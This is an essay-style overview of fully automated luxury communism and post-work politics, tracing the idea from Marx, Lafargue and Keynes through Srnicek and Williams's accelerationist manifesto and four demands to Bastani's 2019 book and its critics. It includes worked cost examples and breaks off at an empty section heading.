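# Fully Automated Luxury Communism and the Post-Work Left's Programme of Full Automation

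## Where the idea came from, up to 2014

Fully automated luxury communism began as a slogan on the British left in the early 2010s and has become a popular name for a wider political programme. Its supporters want machines to do as much necessary work as possible. They want those machines to be owned collectively, through the state, municipalities, cooperatives or public funds, so that the gains do not go to private investors. Everyone would have an income or free services whether or not they had a job, and people would work far fewer hours.

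Supporters call the first of these demands full automation, though they do not mean an end to all labour. They have two main proposals for the guarantee. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work. Universal basic services (UBS) are necessities such as housing, transport, health care and education, free to everyone. A government could offer both. A UBI leaves people to buy housing and transport on the market, whereas UBS provides them outside it. Both proposals draw on the post-work view, which holds that paid work should stop being the centre of life and the condition for having an income. Some supporters also expect post-scarcity, in which goods are so plentiful that nobody needs to ration them by price. The post-work view does not depend on this, since a country could shorten the working week and pay a basic income while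 most things still had prices.

Most of these ideas are much older than the slogan.

### Machines and free time: Marx, Lafargue, Keynes

Supporters usually begin with the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, Karl Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858. Marx argued that competition pushes each capitalist to replace workers with machinery, because machinery cuts the labour time each product needs. Workers gradually move from making the product to supervising the process that makes it, and output comes to depend less on hours worked than on the general state of science and technology. But in Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus labour, the work people do beyond what their wages cover, so capital keeps reducing the labour on which its wealth depends. Marx thought this contradiction would eventually make production for exchange break down, and that free time would replace labour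 time as the measure of wealth. Until then, employers would turn the hours saved into more surplus labour instead of leisure for workers.

Aaron Bastani, the journalist whose 2019 book took the slogan as its title, relies heavily on this text. In *Red Player One*, an interview with The Quietus, he said that one reason his communism looks so unlike the twentieth century's is that the text had no English version until 1973. That helps explain British and American Marxism but not much about the Soviet Union, since a Moscow institute had published the German original between 1939 and 1941. The text is less straightforward than its admirers sometimes suggest. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, accepts that Marx thought machinery could serve emancipation once it no longer existed to extract surplus value, but points to many other passages in the same notebooks that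 complicate this reading.

In a second passage, from the third volume of *Capital* (published posthumously by Friedrich Engels in 1894), Marx separated a "realm of necessity" from a "realm of freedom". Every society, he argued, has to work to feed, house and reproduce itself, and its needs grow as it develops. People can organise this work rationally, under their collective control and with the least effort, but it remains necessary. Full freedom begins only outside this work and requires a shorter working day. New Socialist's *FALC and its Discontents* uses the passage to criticise later advocates of abundance. It argues that they treat the rational control of production as if it were already freedom, a step Marx warned against. The passage is compatible with full automation if that means reducing necessary labour as far as possible, but not if it means abolishing it.

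Paul Lafargue, Marx's son-in-law, argued for shorter hours in his polemic *The Right to Be Lazy*, which first appeared in 1880. He attacked French workers for having demanded a "right to work" in 1848. Workers who laboured twelve hours or more a day, he argued, produced more than anyone could sell, which led to periodic unemployment. Machines could have relieved them, but they competed with the machines by working harder. Lafargue wanted a law that forbade more than three hours of work a day. He thought that short hours and high wages would make labour scarce and expensive, forcing employers to mechanise. This reversed the usual expectation that machines would come first and leisure would follow.

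The forecast that post-work writers cite most often is by John Maynard Keynes, a liberal who wanted capitalism to survive. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, which requires compound growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel because they want to be ahead of their neighbours. He thought that absolute needs were limited and that growth would meet them. He expected new inventions to put people out of work, but only temporarily, while the economy adjusted. By 2030, he thought, the remaining work could be shared out in fifteen-hour weeks of three-hour shifts.

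Keynes did not call for a change in who owned the machines. Growth in the rich countries has largely matched his forecast, but full-time jobs there still commonly take 35 to 40 hours a week. The post-work left concludes from this that productivity does not shorten the week by itself and that ownership and bargaining power decide where the gains go. People friendlier to markets can answer that many people preferred more goods to more time, and that Keynes underrated the needs people feel relative to others. The missed forecast on working hours is compatible with either explanation, and probably with some of both.

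### Refusing work

In the 1960s a group of Italian Marxists around the philosopher Mario Tronti argued that workers' struggles drive capitalist development, because strikes and slowdowns force employers to reorganise the factory and bring in new machinery. Marxists had usually treated those struggles as a reaction to capitalist development. If capital depends on workers' cooperation in this way, their strongest weapon is to withhold it. The "refusal of work" meant strikes outside union control, absenteeism, slowdowns and demands for pay rises with no link to productivity, at plants such as Fiat's Mirafiori works in Turin. The militants were objecting to the idea that a person's income should depend on their usefulness to an employer, not defending idleness.

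Mariarosa Dalla Costa, Selma James, Silvia Federici and other feminists launched the wages-for-housework campaign in 1972. They argued that employers depend on the unpaid work of feeding, clothing, raising and nursing the people they hire, and that this work passes for a natural expression of love because it is unpaid. A wage would show that it was work, and women could then refuse it. Federici made this point in the title of her 1975 pamphlet, *Wages Against Housework*. Angela Davis, one of the campaign's socialist feminist critics, argued in 1981 that payment would tie women to the home. She preferred to industrialise housework, with teams of well-paid workers going from house to house with advanced cleaning machinery. Her proposal is closer to the later programme of automation than the campaign's demand was.

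The American political theorist Kathi Weeks brought these strands together in *The Problem with Work* (2011). She argued that work is a political institution that distributes income, status and power, though people treat it as a fact of nature or a private matter between employer and employee. In her view, the work ethic protects it from criticism, and the left often shares that ethic. Socialists had promised full employment or more fulfilling jobs, and many feminists had sought equality through access to paid work. Weeks wanted less work instead, and demanded a basic income and a thirty-hour week with no cut in pay. She presented basic income as a successor to wages for housework. Both demands rest on the idea that people contribute outside their jobs, but a basic income goes to everyone, so it does not cast women as the people who do the housework. Weeks knew that neither of her demands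 would succeed soon, but she valued them partly because they could make people ask why income should depend on a job at all.

Machines play a small part in her case, which would stand or fall much the same with the technology of 1970.

### The 2013 manifesto

Technology became central to post-work thinking in May 2013, when the website Critical Legal Thinking published Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*. They set out what soon became known as left accelerationism, the position that the left should take over and redirect the technology capitalism has built instead of resisting it. They wrote in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when much of Europe was under austerity and most of the Occupy protest camps were gone.

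Williams and Srnicek argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back. Firms fought over patents and brought out slightly better gadgets, while the larger promises of the mid-twentieth century, such as shorter working hours and space travel, went unmet. Williams and Srnicek wanted to accelerate technological development and release uses for technology that the search for profit had left unexplored. They planned to use the existing systems of production, finance and logistics as a "springboard" to a different economy. They also wanted economic planning aided by computer modelling and large data sets, and cited as a precedent Cybersyn, the Chilean attempt under Salvador Allende to help run an economy through a computer network. They denied that this was techno-utopianism, writing that technology would not dissolve social conflicts but that the left needed it to win them.

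Much of the manifesto attacks other parts of the left. Williams and Srnicek called the preference for the local, for direct action and for leaderless organisation "folk politics". They thought marches and protest camps let people feel they had done something but could not affect a global, abstract economic system. They also thought that movements had made a fetish of open assemblies, and that secrecy and hierarchy had a place in effective politics too. They rejected nostalgia for the post-war factory economy just as firmly, because it had given male workers security in exchange for a lifetime of boredom and had rested on colonial and sexual hierarchies.

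The critic Benjamin Noys introduced the word "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticise thinkers who believed that the way out of capitalism was to push its own tendencies further. Its most extreme representative was Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s worked with a circle called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Land believed that the speed of capital alone would carry the world to a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence would leave human beings behind because they slowed it down. *A Marxist heresy?* recounts that in his later writings he gave up any idea of a future beyond capitalism and treated the state as an obstacle to a process that should be left to run.

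Williams and Srnicek answered that Land had confused speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they argued, but always within the same limits, because projects have to make a profit. Their idea of acceleration included the freedom to choose another direction. They also looked to organised people to act, whereas Land left that to capital.

Critics on the left asked who would carry out this repurposing of technology. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, the manifesto never made that clear, or when it would happen. Earlier Marxists' answer was the industrial working class. Williams and Srnicek said that no ready-made global proletariat existed, and that the left had to assemble one from scattered and insecure groups of workers. This was one of their three medium-term goals, along with media reform and a network of intellectual institutions modelled on the Mont Pelerin Society, the club of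 free-market thinkers that helped prepare the turn to neoliberalism. The objection seems fair as far as it goes, because Williams and Srnicek said that class power needed rebuilding without explaining how, and the most concrete of their three proposals is a job for intellectuals.

None of the three goals concerns income or working hours. Williams and Srnicek wrote that "all of us want to work less" and cited Keynes, but they asked for neither a basic income nor a shorter week. They called for both two years later in *Inventing the Future* (Srnicek and Williams, 2015), in a programme of four demands that combined the manifesto's view of technology with the post-work tradition.

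### The slogan

Bastani made the phrase "fully automated luxury communism" famous but did not invent it. *Socialist Imaginaries and Queer Futures* (Hobson and Modi, 2019) reports that it was already circulating online, at least half as a joke, among left-wingers based mostly in London. In June 2015, *Fully automated luxury communism* (mcm_cmc, 2015) had already described it as a meme among London communists that Bastani and a collective on the blogging site Tumblr had since developed.

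The Anarchist Communist Group's *What is Fully Automated Luxury Communism?* (2020) traces the slogan to people around Plan C, a British group whose members saw the words "Luxury for All" at a demonstration in Berlin, adopted them as a joke and then began to mean them. Plan C's own history (2021) puts the group's membership at around fifty in 2015 and links to an archive of the Luxury Communism blog. Plan C's circle is therefore the most likely source, though the fullest account was written years later and none of these writers names the person who coined the slogan.

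Novara Media, the left-wing outlet Bastani had co-founded in 2011, posted his video on 10 November 2014. As Hobson and Modi summarise it, he asked why people should still fear automation when wages, profitability and living standards were all falling. He saw the problem as automation for profit and proposed automation for the people instead. People might then work ten, twelve or fifteen hours a week and spend the rest of their time learning languages, retraining as engineers, making art or travelling. He ended by asking viewers what they would do with their free time, and people replied under the hashtag #falc. His proposal combined Keynes's idea of a shorter working week with collective control of technology.

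Hobson and Modi like the ambition but find the view of technology inconsistent. They read the slogan as implying that technology creates the conditions for freedom, as though it had a direction of its own, but also that people can use it however they choose. They also call its idea of labour deeply gendered, a criticism with roots in the wages-for-housework campaign.

The word "luxury" had particular significance in Britain in 2014. As New Socialist recounts, real wages had stagnated for decades before austerity began, and going without had become ordinary even for many people in work. Opponents meanwhile assumed that socialists ought to want less. The Conservative politician Louise Mensch had mocked the Occupy London protesters for buying coffee from chains and using iPhones. The critic Mark Fisher objected to the joke's premise that anyone who demands that needs be met must first give up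 desire. Calling communism luxurious was a way to reject that premise, along with the picture of communism as queues and grey housing blocks.

By June 2016 luxury communism had its own conference in Weimar, where Fisher gave the talk later published as Fisher (2023), in *Designer Communism*. Fisher and Thorne (2017), in *Luxury Communism*, gave the warmest description of the idea: social housing with stained glass, public baths with frescoed ceilings, and the abolition of second class. Bastani later defined luxury more drily as whatever exceeds the necessary, and told The Quietus that the necessary amounted to universal basic services.

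New Socialist doubts that "luxury" can be used this way. Marx used the word for goods that only the capitalist class consumes. If everyone had them, the category would lose its meaning, so "luxury communism" is a contradiction in terms. The objection applies only partly to Fisher and Thorne's examples, because a whole town can enjoy a frescoed ceiling at once. But the examples fit less well with "fully automated", since people value frescoes and stained glass partly because somebody made them by hand.

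## The 2015 programme: four demands and the first objections

In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams largely dropped the word "accelerationism", which they thought had acquired too many competing meanings. They kept the manifesto's attack on the left's habits and added an explanation of why stable work was becoming scarce and a list of demands.

### The diagnosis

Srnicek and Williams now also used the term "folk politics" to criticise reacting to events instead of planning, and trusting personal experience over structural analysis. One example was the 2001 Summit of the Americas, where demonstrators pulled down the fence around the convention centre and then mostly stayed where they were. They accepted that local action can keep a hospital open or stop an eviction. But British campaigners were winning such fights while the government kept privatising the health service.

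They attribute the shortage of work only partly to technology. The surplus population, meaning people who must sell their labour to live but cannot find stable paid work, also grows through dispossession. Peasants who lose their land must find paid work, and the entry of China, India and the former communist countries into the world economy made about 1.5 billion more people dependent on wages. Employers also add to the surplus population when they shut out women or racial minorities, or hire them last and fire them first.

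Srnicek and Williams were more careful about technology than their subtitle, *Postcapitalism and a World Without Work*, suggests. Cash machines let American banks run a branch with fewer tellers, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers held steady. Unemployment rises if demand does not grow enough to create replacement jobs, or if the skills required change faster than people can learn them. It can also rise if a technology is so widely useful that even new industries need few workers. Srnicek and Williams thought several of these conditions held in 2015.

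The size of the surplus population depends heavily on the definition. The International Labour Organization counted 201 million unemployed people, 5.9 per cent of the workforce. The polling firm Gallup counted only formal work of at least thirty hours a week as employment, which excluded 74 per cent of the world's labour force. Another estimate reached 61 per cent of working-age people by including the economically inactive, some of whom are students. Srnicek and Williams used the broad measures to conclude that the surplus population outnumbers the formal working class. They also conceded in an endnote that the arrival of China and the former Soviet states was a one-off, so dispossession would matter less in future. Their forecast therefore depends more on technology.

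### The four demands

Srnicek and Williams called their demands "non-reformist reforms". Governments could start on them under capitalism, but each would strengthen workers and make further change easier to win. They aimed to replace neoliberalism, the pro-market consensus of recent decades, and expected this to take decades. They did not expect the demands to end capitalism.

To achieve full automation, Srnicek and Williams wanted governments to fund labour-saving research, subsidise machines that replace workers, and raise minimum wages so that cheap labour stops competing with machinery. They expected some work to remain, because machines in 2015 were poor at creative work and at tasks that rely on knowledge people cannot spell out, many machines cost more than the workers they would replace, and many people believe that human beings should look after children. They thought the engineering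 problems looked insurmountable for two decades, but added that people had said much the same about self-driving cars ten years earlier. Progress since 2015 has supported this caveat more than the forecast.

They also wanted a shorter working week with no cut in pay, preferably as a three-day weekend, which would save a day's commuting. By their account, the American week fell from sixty hours in 1900 to just under thirty-five during the Depression, and a law setting a thirty-hour week seemed close. After the war, the week settled at around forty hours in much of the West. They expected a shorter week to spread the remaining work, cut energy use and reduce stress. Above all, they expected it to reduce the supply of labour, which would make workers harder to replace.

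Srnicek and Williams set three conditions for the UBI. It had to be enough to live on. It had to go to everyone, and they wanted campaigners to keep challenging attempts to restrict it by citizenship or to exclude prisoners. And it had to supplement a revived welfare state, because the conservative version, which replaces services with a lump sum, would turn those services into markets. They thought taxes and cuts elsewhere could cover the cost fairly easily. They saw the main benefit as political, because people who can live without a job can refuse a bad one and can strike without worrying about lost pay.

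The fourth demand, a weaker work ethic, concerns culture more than policy. Presidents Nixon and Carter both tried to pass a form of guaranteed income, and Srnicek and Williams blame the failure mainly on the belief that people should earn their keep. Many of the working poor opposed the plan because they feared being seen as welfare recipients, and racial prejudice made that fear worse. Against the belief in earning one's keep, the book cites a survey in which only 13 per cent of people worldwide found their jobs engaging. The survey is evidence of boredom but may not count against the work ethic, since, as Srnicek and Williams observe, people who dislike their own jobs still expect everyone else to work.

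### How the demands fit together

The UBI is supposed to speed up automation. If a warehouse job pays £12 an hour and a machine could do the work for £14, employers won't buy the machine. Once people have enough to live on, they can turn the job down, and the employer may have to offer £16 to fill it. The machine is then cheaper. Unpleasant jobs therefore become either better paid or automated, and Srnicek and Williams would be happy with either result.

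This works only if the UBI is large enough. Someone who receives £50 a week still needs the warehouse job and can now afford to take it for less, so a low UBI would subsidise employers. The effect on wages is also uncertain, because people who refuse work make labour scarcer while the machines that replace them make it plentiful again. The shorter working week is meant partly to keep labour scarce.

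A shorter week on full pay also has a cost. Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours each at £600 a week, and each makes one unit an hour, for a total of 4,000 units a week. New machines raise hourly output by 25 per cent, so the same output needs only 3,200 hours. The firm can dismiss 20 people or shorten everyone's week.

| | Workers | Hours each | Weekly wage bill | Labour cost per unit |
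|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 40 | £60,000 | £15 |
| 20 people go | 80 | 40 | £48,000 | £12 |
| Everyone works less | 100 | 32 | £60,000 | £15 |

If the firm dismisses 20 people, it saves £12,000 a week and can use that to pay for the machines. If everyone instead works 32 hours for the same weekly pay, hourly pay rises from £15 to £18.75. Workers take the whole gain as free time, and nothing is left for the machines. Suppose the machines cost £4,000 a week, or £1 a unit. A firm that shares out the work then spends £16 a unit on labour and machines, while a rival that dismisses 20 people spends £13.

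Few employers would choose to be the first firm. Workers would have to impose the shorter week on a whole industry at once, by union agreement or by law, or find someone else to pay for the machines. They could also accept a smaller cut in hours. At 35 hours the same 100 people would make 4,375 units, and wages and machines together would cost about £14.63 a unit, slightly less than before. But the firm would then need buyers for 9 per cent more goods.

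The problem is worse where output per hour does not rise. If nurses go from 40 hours a week to 32 on the same weekly pay, an hour of nursing costs 25 per cent more. Srnicek and Williams recognised that industries differ in this way, and wanted legislation as well as union bargaining. Their claim that shorter hours strengthen workers is plausible, but it does not explain how a weak labour movement wins the first reduction.

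### A Mont Pelerin of the left

Srnicek and Williams's plan for building that strength drew on the strategy of their opponents in Friedrich Hayek's Mont Pelerin Society. The society first met in 1947, when Keynesian policy was dominant, and set out to change elite opinion over the long run. Its members and allies founded think tanks, wrote for newspapers and moved into government. When unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, Keynesian economists had no ready answer, while Hayek's allies had an explanation and a set of policies. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to prepare for a crisis of work in the same way, but with a mass movement alongside the think tanks. Parties, unions, media organisations and street protest would each have a different role.

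The comparison with Hayek's project may overstate the left's chances. A Swiss businessman helped to pay for that project, and its think tanks campaigned against trade union power, which many employers had reason to support. A post-work campaign would ask for money to make employees harder to control. Srnicek and Williams answer that many capitalists did not at first see neoliberalism as in their interests, and that elite support cannot explain why the ideas took some forty years to win. That is a fair point about how the ideas spread, but it does not show who would fund the left's campaign.

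Williams later cited the far right as a more recent model. In Typesetter's *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed*, an April 2026 interview about the book's Chinese edition, he credited the far right with a flexible campaign to take over institutions, media and online spaces. He took its success as evidence that the left still needs a long-term strategy of this kind.

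Full automation would also weaken one of the movement's own sources of power, workers' ability to disrupt the economy by stopping work. Dockers were powerful because goods had to pass through their hands, until shipping containers allowed ports to automate much of the work. Srnicek and Williams expected self-driving vehicles and automated factories to weaken other workers in the same way. They hoped that the few who remained, such as programmers and technicians, would be able to stop a whole system, and that people without a workplace would block roads and ports, as unemployed workers had done in Argentina. A few technicians could probably shut down an automated factory, but it is less clear why they would do so to win free time for everyone else.

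### Is automation to blame?

The book's most quoted figure is that 47 to 80 per cent of jobs could be automated. The range combines separate studies of what technology might be able to do. Its lower end comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who published their estimate for the United States in 2013. In their diagnosis, Srnicek and Williams use the range as a warning about the next two decades, although they add that technical estimates alone cannot predict unemployment. In their demands, they use it as a target for measuring the movement's success. The economic data of the time did not fit the warning well.

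If a factory replaces half its workers and makes as much as before, its output per worker doubles. A wave of automation should therefore show up as fast productivity growth, but productivity was growing slowly. Srnicek and Williams replied that low wages discourage firms from buying machines. This makes sense, but it implies that much of the automation had not happened yet, so it could not have caused much of the existing shortage of work. They also argued that digital investment takes five to fifteen years to raise productivity, which was reasonable in 2015 and could be tested against later figures. The reply they considered most important was that people should bring about full automation whether or not it is already under way. This defends the demand for full automation, but it doesn't support their claim that automation was already causing a shortage of work.

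In 2019 and 2020, the economic historian Aaron Benanav agreed that the world had too few good jobs but blamed slow growth. As more countries industrialised, the world's factories became able to make more than they could profitably sell. Expansion slowed from the 1970s, and no other sector replaced manufacturing as a source of growth.

The argument uses the approximation that job growth equals output growth minus growth in productivity, or output per worker. If, for illustration, output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 4 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. If both slow to 1.5 per cent, employment stops growing, even though productivity is rising much more slowly. In an automation boom, output might grow by 5 per cent and productivity by 6 per cent, so employment would shrink by about 1 per cent. Both slow growth and automation can leave people short of work, but only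 automation requires fast productivity growth. The figures that Srnicek and Williams had to explain away are therefore what we would expect if Benanav is right.

Benanav accepted that machines destroy jobs. Farming, for example, employed 47 per cent of Italy's workforce in 1950 and less than 5 per cent by 2010. The effect on the whole economy depends on whether other industries hire the people who leave, and he thought slow growth was preventing this. He expected the main result to be underemployment in insecure jobs, because most people cannot afford to stay unemployed for long. Srnicek and Williams say something similar about precarious work, and they discuss slow growth too. They and Benanav disagree mainly about how much to blame on technology, and the evidence of the 2010s better supports Benanav.

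Benanav also proposes a different remedy. He thinks people could reach post-scarcity without full automation if they took production under common control, shared out the work that remained necessary and gave everyone free access to the basics. He regards a UBI as a poor substitute, since it would leave investment in private hands and might amount to little more than a slightly higher social wage. But sharing out necessary work means agreeing on who does the unpleasant jobs. Srnicek and Williams would let the pay for those jobs rise until someone accepts them or a machine takes over.

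### Money, the state and care

The social theorists Ana Cecilia Dinerstein and Frederick Harry Pitts object to the UBI itself. They argue that capitalism makes people depend on money to live, and that a UBI keeps that dependence while changing who pays. People would rely on the state, which needs a profitable economy to raise the money, and would no longer have the wage to fight over. Helen Hester and Will Stronge, who advocate post-work politics, reply that such critics mistake one or two policies for all of post-work thought, which also concerns working hours, unpaid work and the value people place on work.

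The reply works better against the charge of naivety than against the worry about the state. Srnicek and Williams acknowledged that their proposals would not end capitalism, and predicted that a UBI introduced under the conditions of 2015 would almost certainly fall below the poverty line. They expected a generous one to survive because so many people would benefit from it. Voters often protect popular benefits, but a government could still let the payment fall behind prices, and people who had given up their jobs would have little bargaining power.

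Care work poses another difficulty for the programme. Srnicek and Williams declined to choose between keeping care as human work that society values more and automating much of it, including intimate tasks that some people might prefer a machine to do. Neither option fits easily with the link between a UBI and automation. If carers can refuse low pay and no machine can replace them, care becomes more expensive, and someone has to pay for it or do it unpaid. Srnicek and Williams also acknowledged in their endnotes that household appliances have tended to raise the demands of housework instead of freeing time.

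Hester and Srnicek took up that problem in *After Work* (2023). They argued that standards of cleanliness and childcare had risen along with the technology, so a century of appliances saved much less time than people expected. Their proposals rely less on machines and more on shared care, good public facilities and people's control over their own time. This substantial change of emphasis from 2015 brings the programme closer to the feminist campaigns it had drawn on.

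### The missing demand

None of the four demands changes who owns the machines. In the example of the 100 workers, the £12,000 a week goes to the firm's owners unless employees or the tax authorities can get it from them. Srnicek and Williams warned that under existing conditions the benefits of new technology would go to "their wealthy owners". Elsewhere in the book, they do list the collectivising of automated factories as a subject for research, and they want democratic control over the public money that pays for new technology. They also praise the Lucas Plan of the 1970s, in which workers at a British arms supplier designed 150 socially useful products that the company could make instead. They wanted the left to start researching a replacement for markets straight away, though they expected the search to continue into a post-work society.

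One argument for putting the four demands ahead of ownership is that a shorter week can attract people who would never vote for public ownership, and that stronger workers could then demand more. But until they do, owners decide where to invest, and they can invest less or move elsewhere when wages and taxes rise.

Williams now partly agrees with the critics. He told Typesetter that the book should have put "significantly more emphasis on the problem of capital itself" and on the need to confront it. He also said it omitted the environmental crisis, which he and Srnicek had considered covering but cut, largely for space. The book does count lower energy use among the benefits of a shorter working week, but its introduction also promises "virtually limitless" clean power and says little about the materials that abundance for everyone would need. Williams still holds the main thesis, that technology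 will reduce work only if political movements make it do so, and he thinks events since 2015 have shown how necessary such movements are. But he says a successful left politics has not obviously emerged in America, China or Europe.

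## Bastani's 2019 book: five technologies and a political plan

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, published by Verso in June 2019, Bastani wrote more about capital and the environment than Srnicek and Williams had. Jeremy Corbyn, a socialist, led the Labour Party at the time, and Bastani was one of his prominent supporters in the media. Most of the book describes technologies that Bastani expects to make goods plentiful. The last part sets out what a left-wing government should do with these technologies.

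### Three disruptions and five crises

Bastani divides history by three technological upheavals, which he calls disruptions. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and gave people a surplus of food. The Industrial Revolution added fossil fuels and machines. The present disruption rests on the transistor and the integrated circuit, which made information cheap to store, process and copy. In a mostly favourable review, *Political pragmatism and utopian anticipation*, Connolly (2019) recommends reading this as a symbolic framework more than as exact history. Elaine Graham-Leigh, who reviewed the book for the socialist website Counterfire, is more critical and disputes Bastani's claim that abstract thought began with farming, citing the older cave paintings at Lascaux.

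Bastani thinks capitalism faces five crises it cannot solve: climate change, shortages of resources such as energy and fresh water, ageing populations, a growing surplus population among the world's poor, and unemployment as machines take over work. In his view, the 2008 financial crash began a long breakdown.

Bastani defines communism as a society without work or scarcity, where labour and leisure merge. In *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, an extract from the book, Bastani (2020) calls socialism a stepping stone because it still has jobs and shortages. He argues that the technology for communism did not exist before the late 1960s, and that the Bolsheviks could no more have built it than Leonardo da Vinci could have built an aeroplane. Bruce Robinson (2019), reviewing the book for the socialist group Workers' Liberty, replies that mid-twentieth-century economies could already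 have provided enough housing, health care, food and education for a workable socialism. He also notes that Bastani expects some jobs to survive in health, teaching and the care of old people. That is hard to reconcile with a society without work.

### Extreme supply

The book's economic argument concerns marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit of a good. Suppose a company spends £10 million writing a program that costs a penny to copy. If anyone can sell copies, competition pushes the price down to about a penny and the company never recovers its £10 million. With a copyright it can charge £50, but this creates what Bastani calls artificial scarcity, in which people who would have paid £20 go without a copy that costs a penny to make.

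Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, traces the idea to the economist Paul Romer, who treated new technology as a better arrangement of existing knowledge. Bastani goes further, arguing that the instructions for making things account for a growing share of their value, so the prices of labour, energy, raw materials, medicine and food should fall towards zero, like that of software. He calls this tendency "extreme supply" and thinks that as it spreads, production for profit starts to malfunction.

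Economic history does little to support that last point. The review on the British website UnHerd cites artificial light, which cost about $150 an hour in 1800, in today's prices, and about five cents by the end of the twentieth century. Companies still make lamps at a profit. Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism—A Review*, by a free-market economist, adds that Google and Facebook became rich by giving services away and earning money in other ways. Abundance did ruin many travel agents, but other businesses took their place.

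Bastani accepts that companies can use patents and copyrights to hold off abundance. This makes his position easier to defend but weaker, because capitalism would then survive extreme supply, though it would waste part of the benefit. A government could respond by shortening patents or funding more research itself.

### The five fields

The middle part of *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* has a chapter on each of five fields, beginning with labour. Bastani expects robots and artificial intelligence to do most of today's work. He doubts that new occupations will absorb the displaced workers, because by his count 80 per cent of today's professions existed a century ago. He quotes a 1987 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that rising output had created more jobs than labour-saving technology had eliminated. Bastani concedes that two centuries of experience support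 this, but objects that this pattern gives people more goods instead of more free time.

Bastani expects solar and wind power, with batteries, to end energy scarcity, and wants the world to stop using fossil fuels by 2040. Solar supplied nearly 9 per cent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2025, according to the think tank Ember. Levy (2020), in *Getting Lost on the Road to Communist Utopia*, points out that only about a quarter of fuel goes to generating electricity, and that transport, heating and industry are harder to change.

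Batteries need minerals such as lithium and cobalt, and Bastani accepts that Earth's supply is finite. He proposes mining asteroids. His main example is 16 Psyche, a metal-rich body between Mars and Jupiter, whose iron he values at $10,000 quadrillion. Levy found that Lindy Elkins-Tanton, the scientist who produced this figure, had calculated it for fun. She called it a fantasy, because the iron would lose its value on Earth and nobody has a way to bring it here. A collapse in price would suit Bastani, who wants metal to be cheap, but his plan still requires a way to transport it. As of 2025, the largest sample any spacecraft had brought back from an asteroid weighed about 122 grams.

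In medicine, Bastani expects genome sequencing and gene editing to overcome nearly all forms of disease, including those of old age. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported the first gene-editing treatment designed for a single patient, a baby with a rare metabolic disorder caused by one faulty gene. The treatment took about six months to develop. Most illnesses of old age involve many genes and a lifetime of wear, so there is no single gene to correct.

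Bastani also expects meat, eggs and milk made without animals to replace livestock farming. This would free land and labour, though he warns it might use more energy than farming. By September 2025, seven American states had banned the sale of meat grown from cells.

These forecasts depend on one another. Cultured meat needs cheap energy, cheap energy needs minerals, and Bastani thinks the minerals will eventually have to come from asteroids. The other forecasts therefore depend on asteroid mining, the least developed of the technologies. A more cautious version of the argument could rely on recycling and cobalt-free batteries, which many electric cars already use, but it could not include the promise of unlimited resources.

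### Cheap but not free

Solar panels provide the best evidence for Bastani's view of costs. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright found that cost falls by about the same percentage each time the total produced so far doubles. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts this at about 20 per cent for solar panels. At that rate, a panel that costs £100 at the start costs £100 × 0.8ⁿ after *n* doublings.

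| Doublings | Cumulative output | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | £100.00 |
| 1 | 2 | £80.00 |
| 5 | 32 | £32.77 |
| 10 | 1,024 | £10.74 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | £1.15 |

Ten doublings leave about 11 per cent of the starting cost. The price of solar panels fell from $106 to $0.38 a watt between 1976 and 2019, over almost twenty-one doublings. That is a steeper fall of 23.7 per cent per doubling, the same rate that the blog post *case for radical solar optimism* (2026) gives for the past 48 years. At that rate, ten doublings leave less than 7 per cent.

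The cost never reaches zero, because each doubling removes a fifth of what remains. Each further saving is also smaller and takes more new production. In the table, the first doubling saves £20, while the tenth saves £2.68 and takes 512 times as much new production.

Panels also account for only about a third of the cost of solar electricity, according to Naam (2020) in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap*. If panels make up £30 of a £90 total and become 89 per cent cheaper, the total falls only to about £63 unless the other costs fall as well. Most products do not follow this kind of curve. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among those that do not.

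Nobody can make more land in a city centre. Suppose a flat there sells for £400,000, with £150,000 for the building and £250,000 for the site. If automation cuts the cost of the building to £16,000 but buyers will still pay £400,000 to live there, the site becomes worth £384,000 and the landowner gets the whole saving. Taller buildings would help, but only a limited number of homes can be within a short walk of the same station.

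Status goods are a different problem, because people value them partly for what others lack. Automation can't give everyone the best table in the restaurant, even if it might give everyone a chauffeur. Bastani promises lives equivalent to those of today's billionaires, who buy many such goods. However cheap energy becomes, people will still need a way to decide who gets the good locations and the best tables.

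### The limits of the earth

Ecological critics doubt that the planet can support even the goods that do get cheaper. Bastani cites a fall in British energy use of 2 per cent a year since the turn of the millennium. Radical Philosophy's *Fully automated luxury barbarism* answers that Britain moved much of its production abroad. Its carbon footprint, including imports, fell by at most 1 per cent a year. Dale adds that solar power may supplement fossil fuels instead of replacing them, and that Chinese factories make the panels using coal power. In Society and Space's *From scarcity to abundance and beyond*, Ville Kellokumpu worries most about time. Bastani's plan requires space mining to arrive before ecosystems collapse, and Kellokumpu gives that at most an even chance.

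Bastani's reply is mainly political. In Huck's interview *Could fully automated luxury communism ever work?* (2019), he said that countries cannot decarbonise quickly unless working people see that they will gain from it. Graham-Leigh, though critical of most of his forecasts, agrees that renewables could generate enough electricity for everyone's needs. The ecological objections are convincing against asteroid mining and universal billionaire lifestyles, but much weaker against his case for building solar power faster, insulating homes and providing free public transport.

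### Elections, towns and banks

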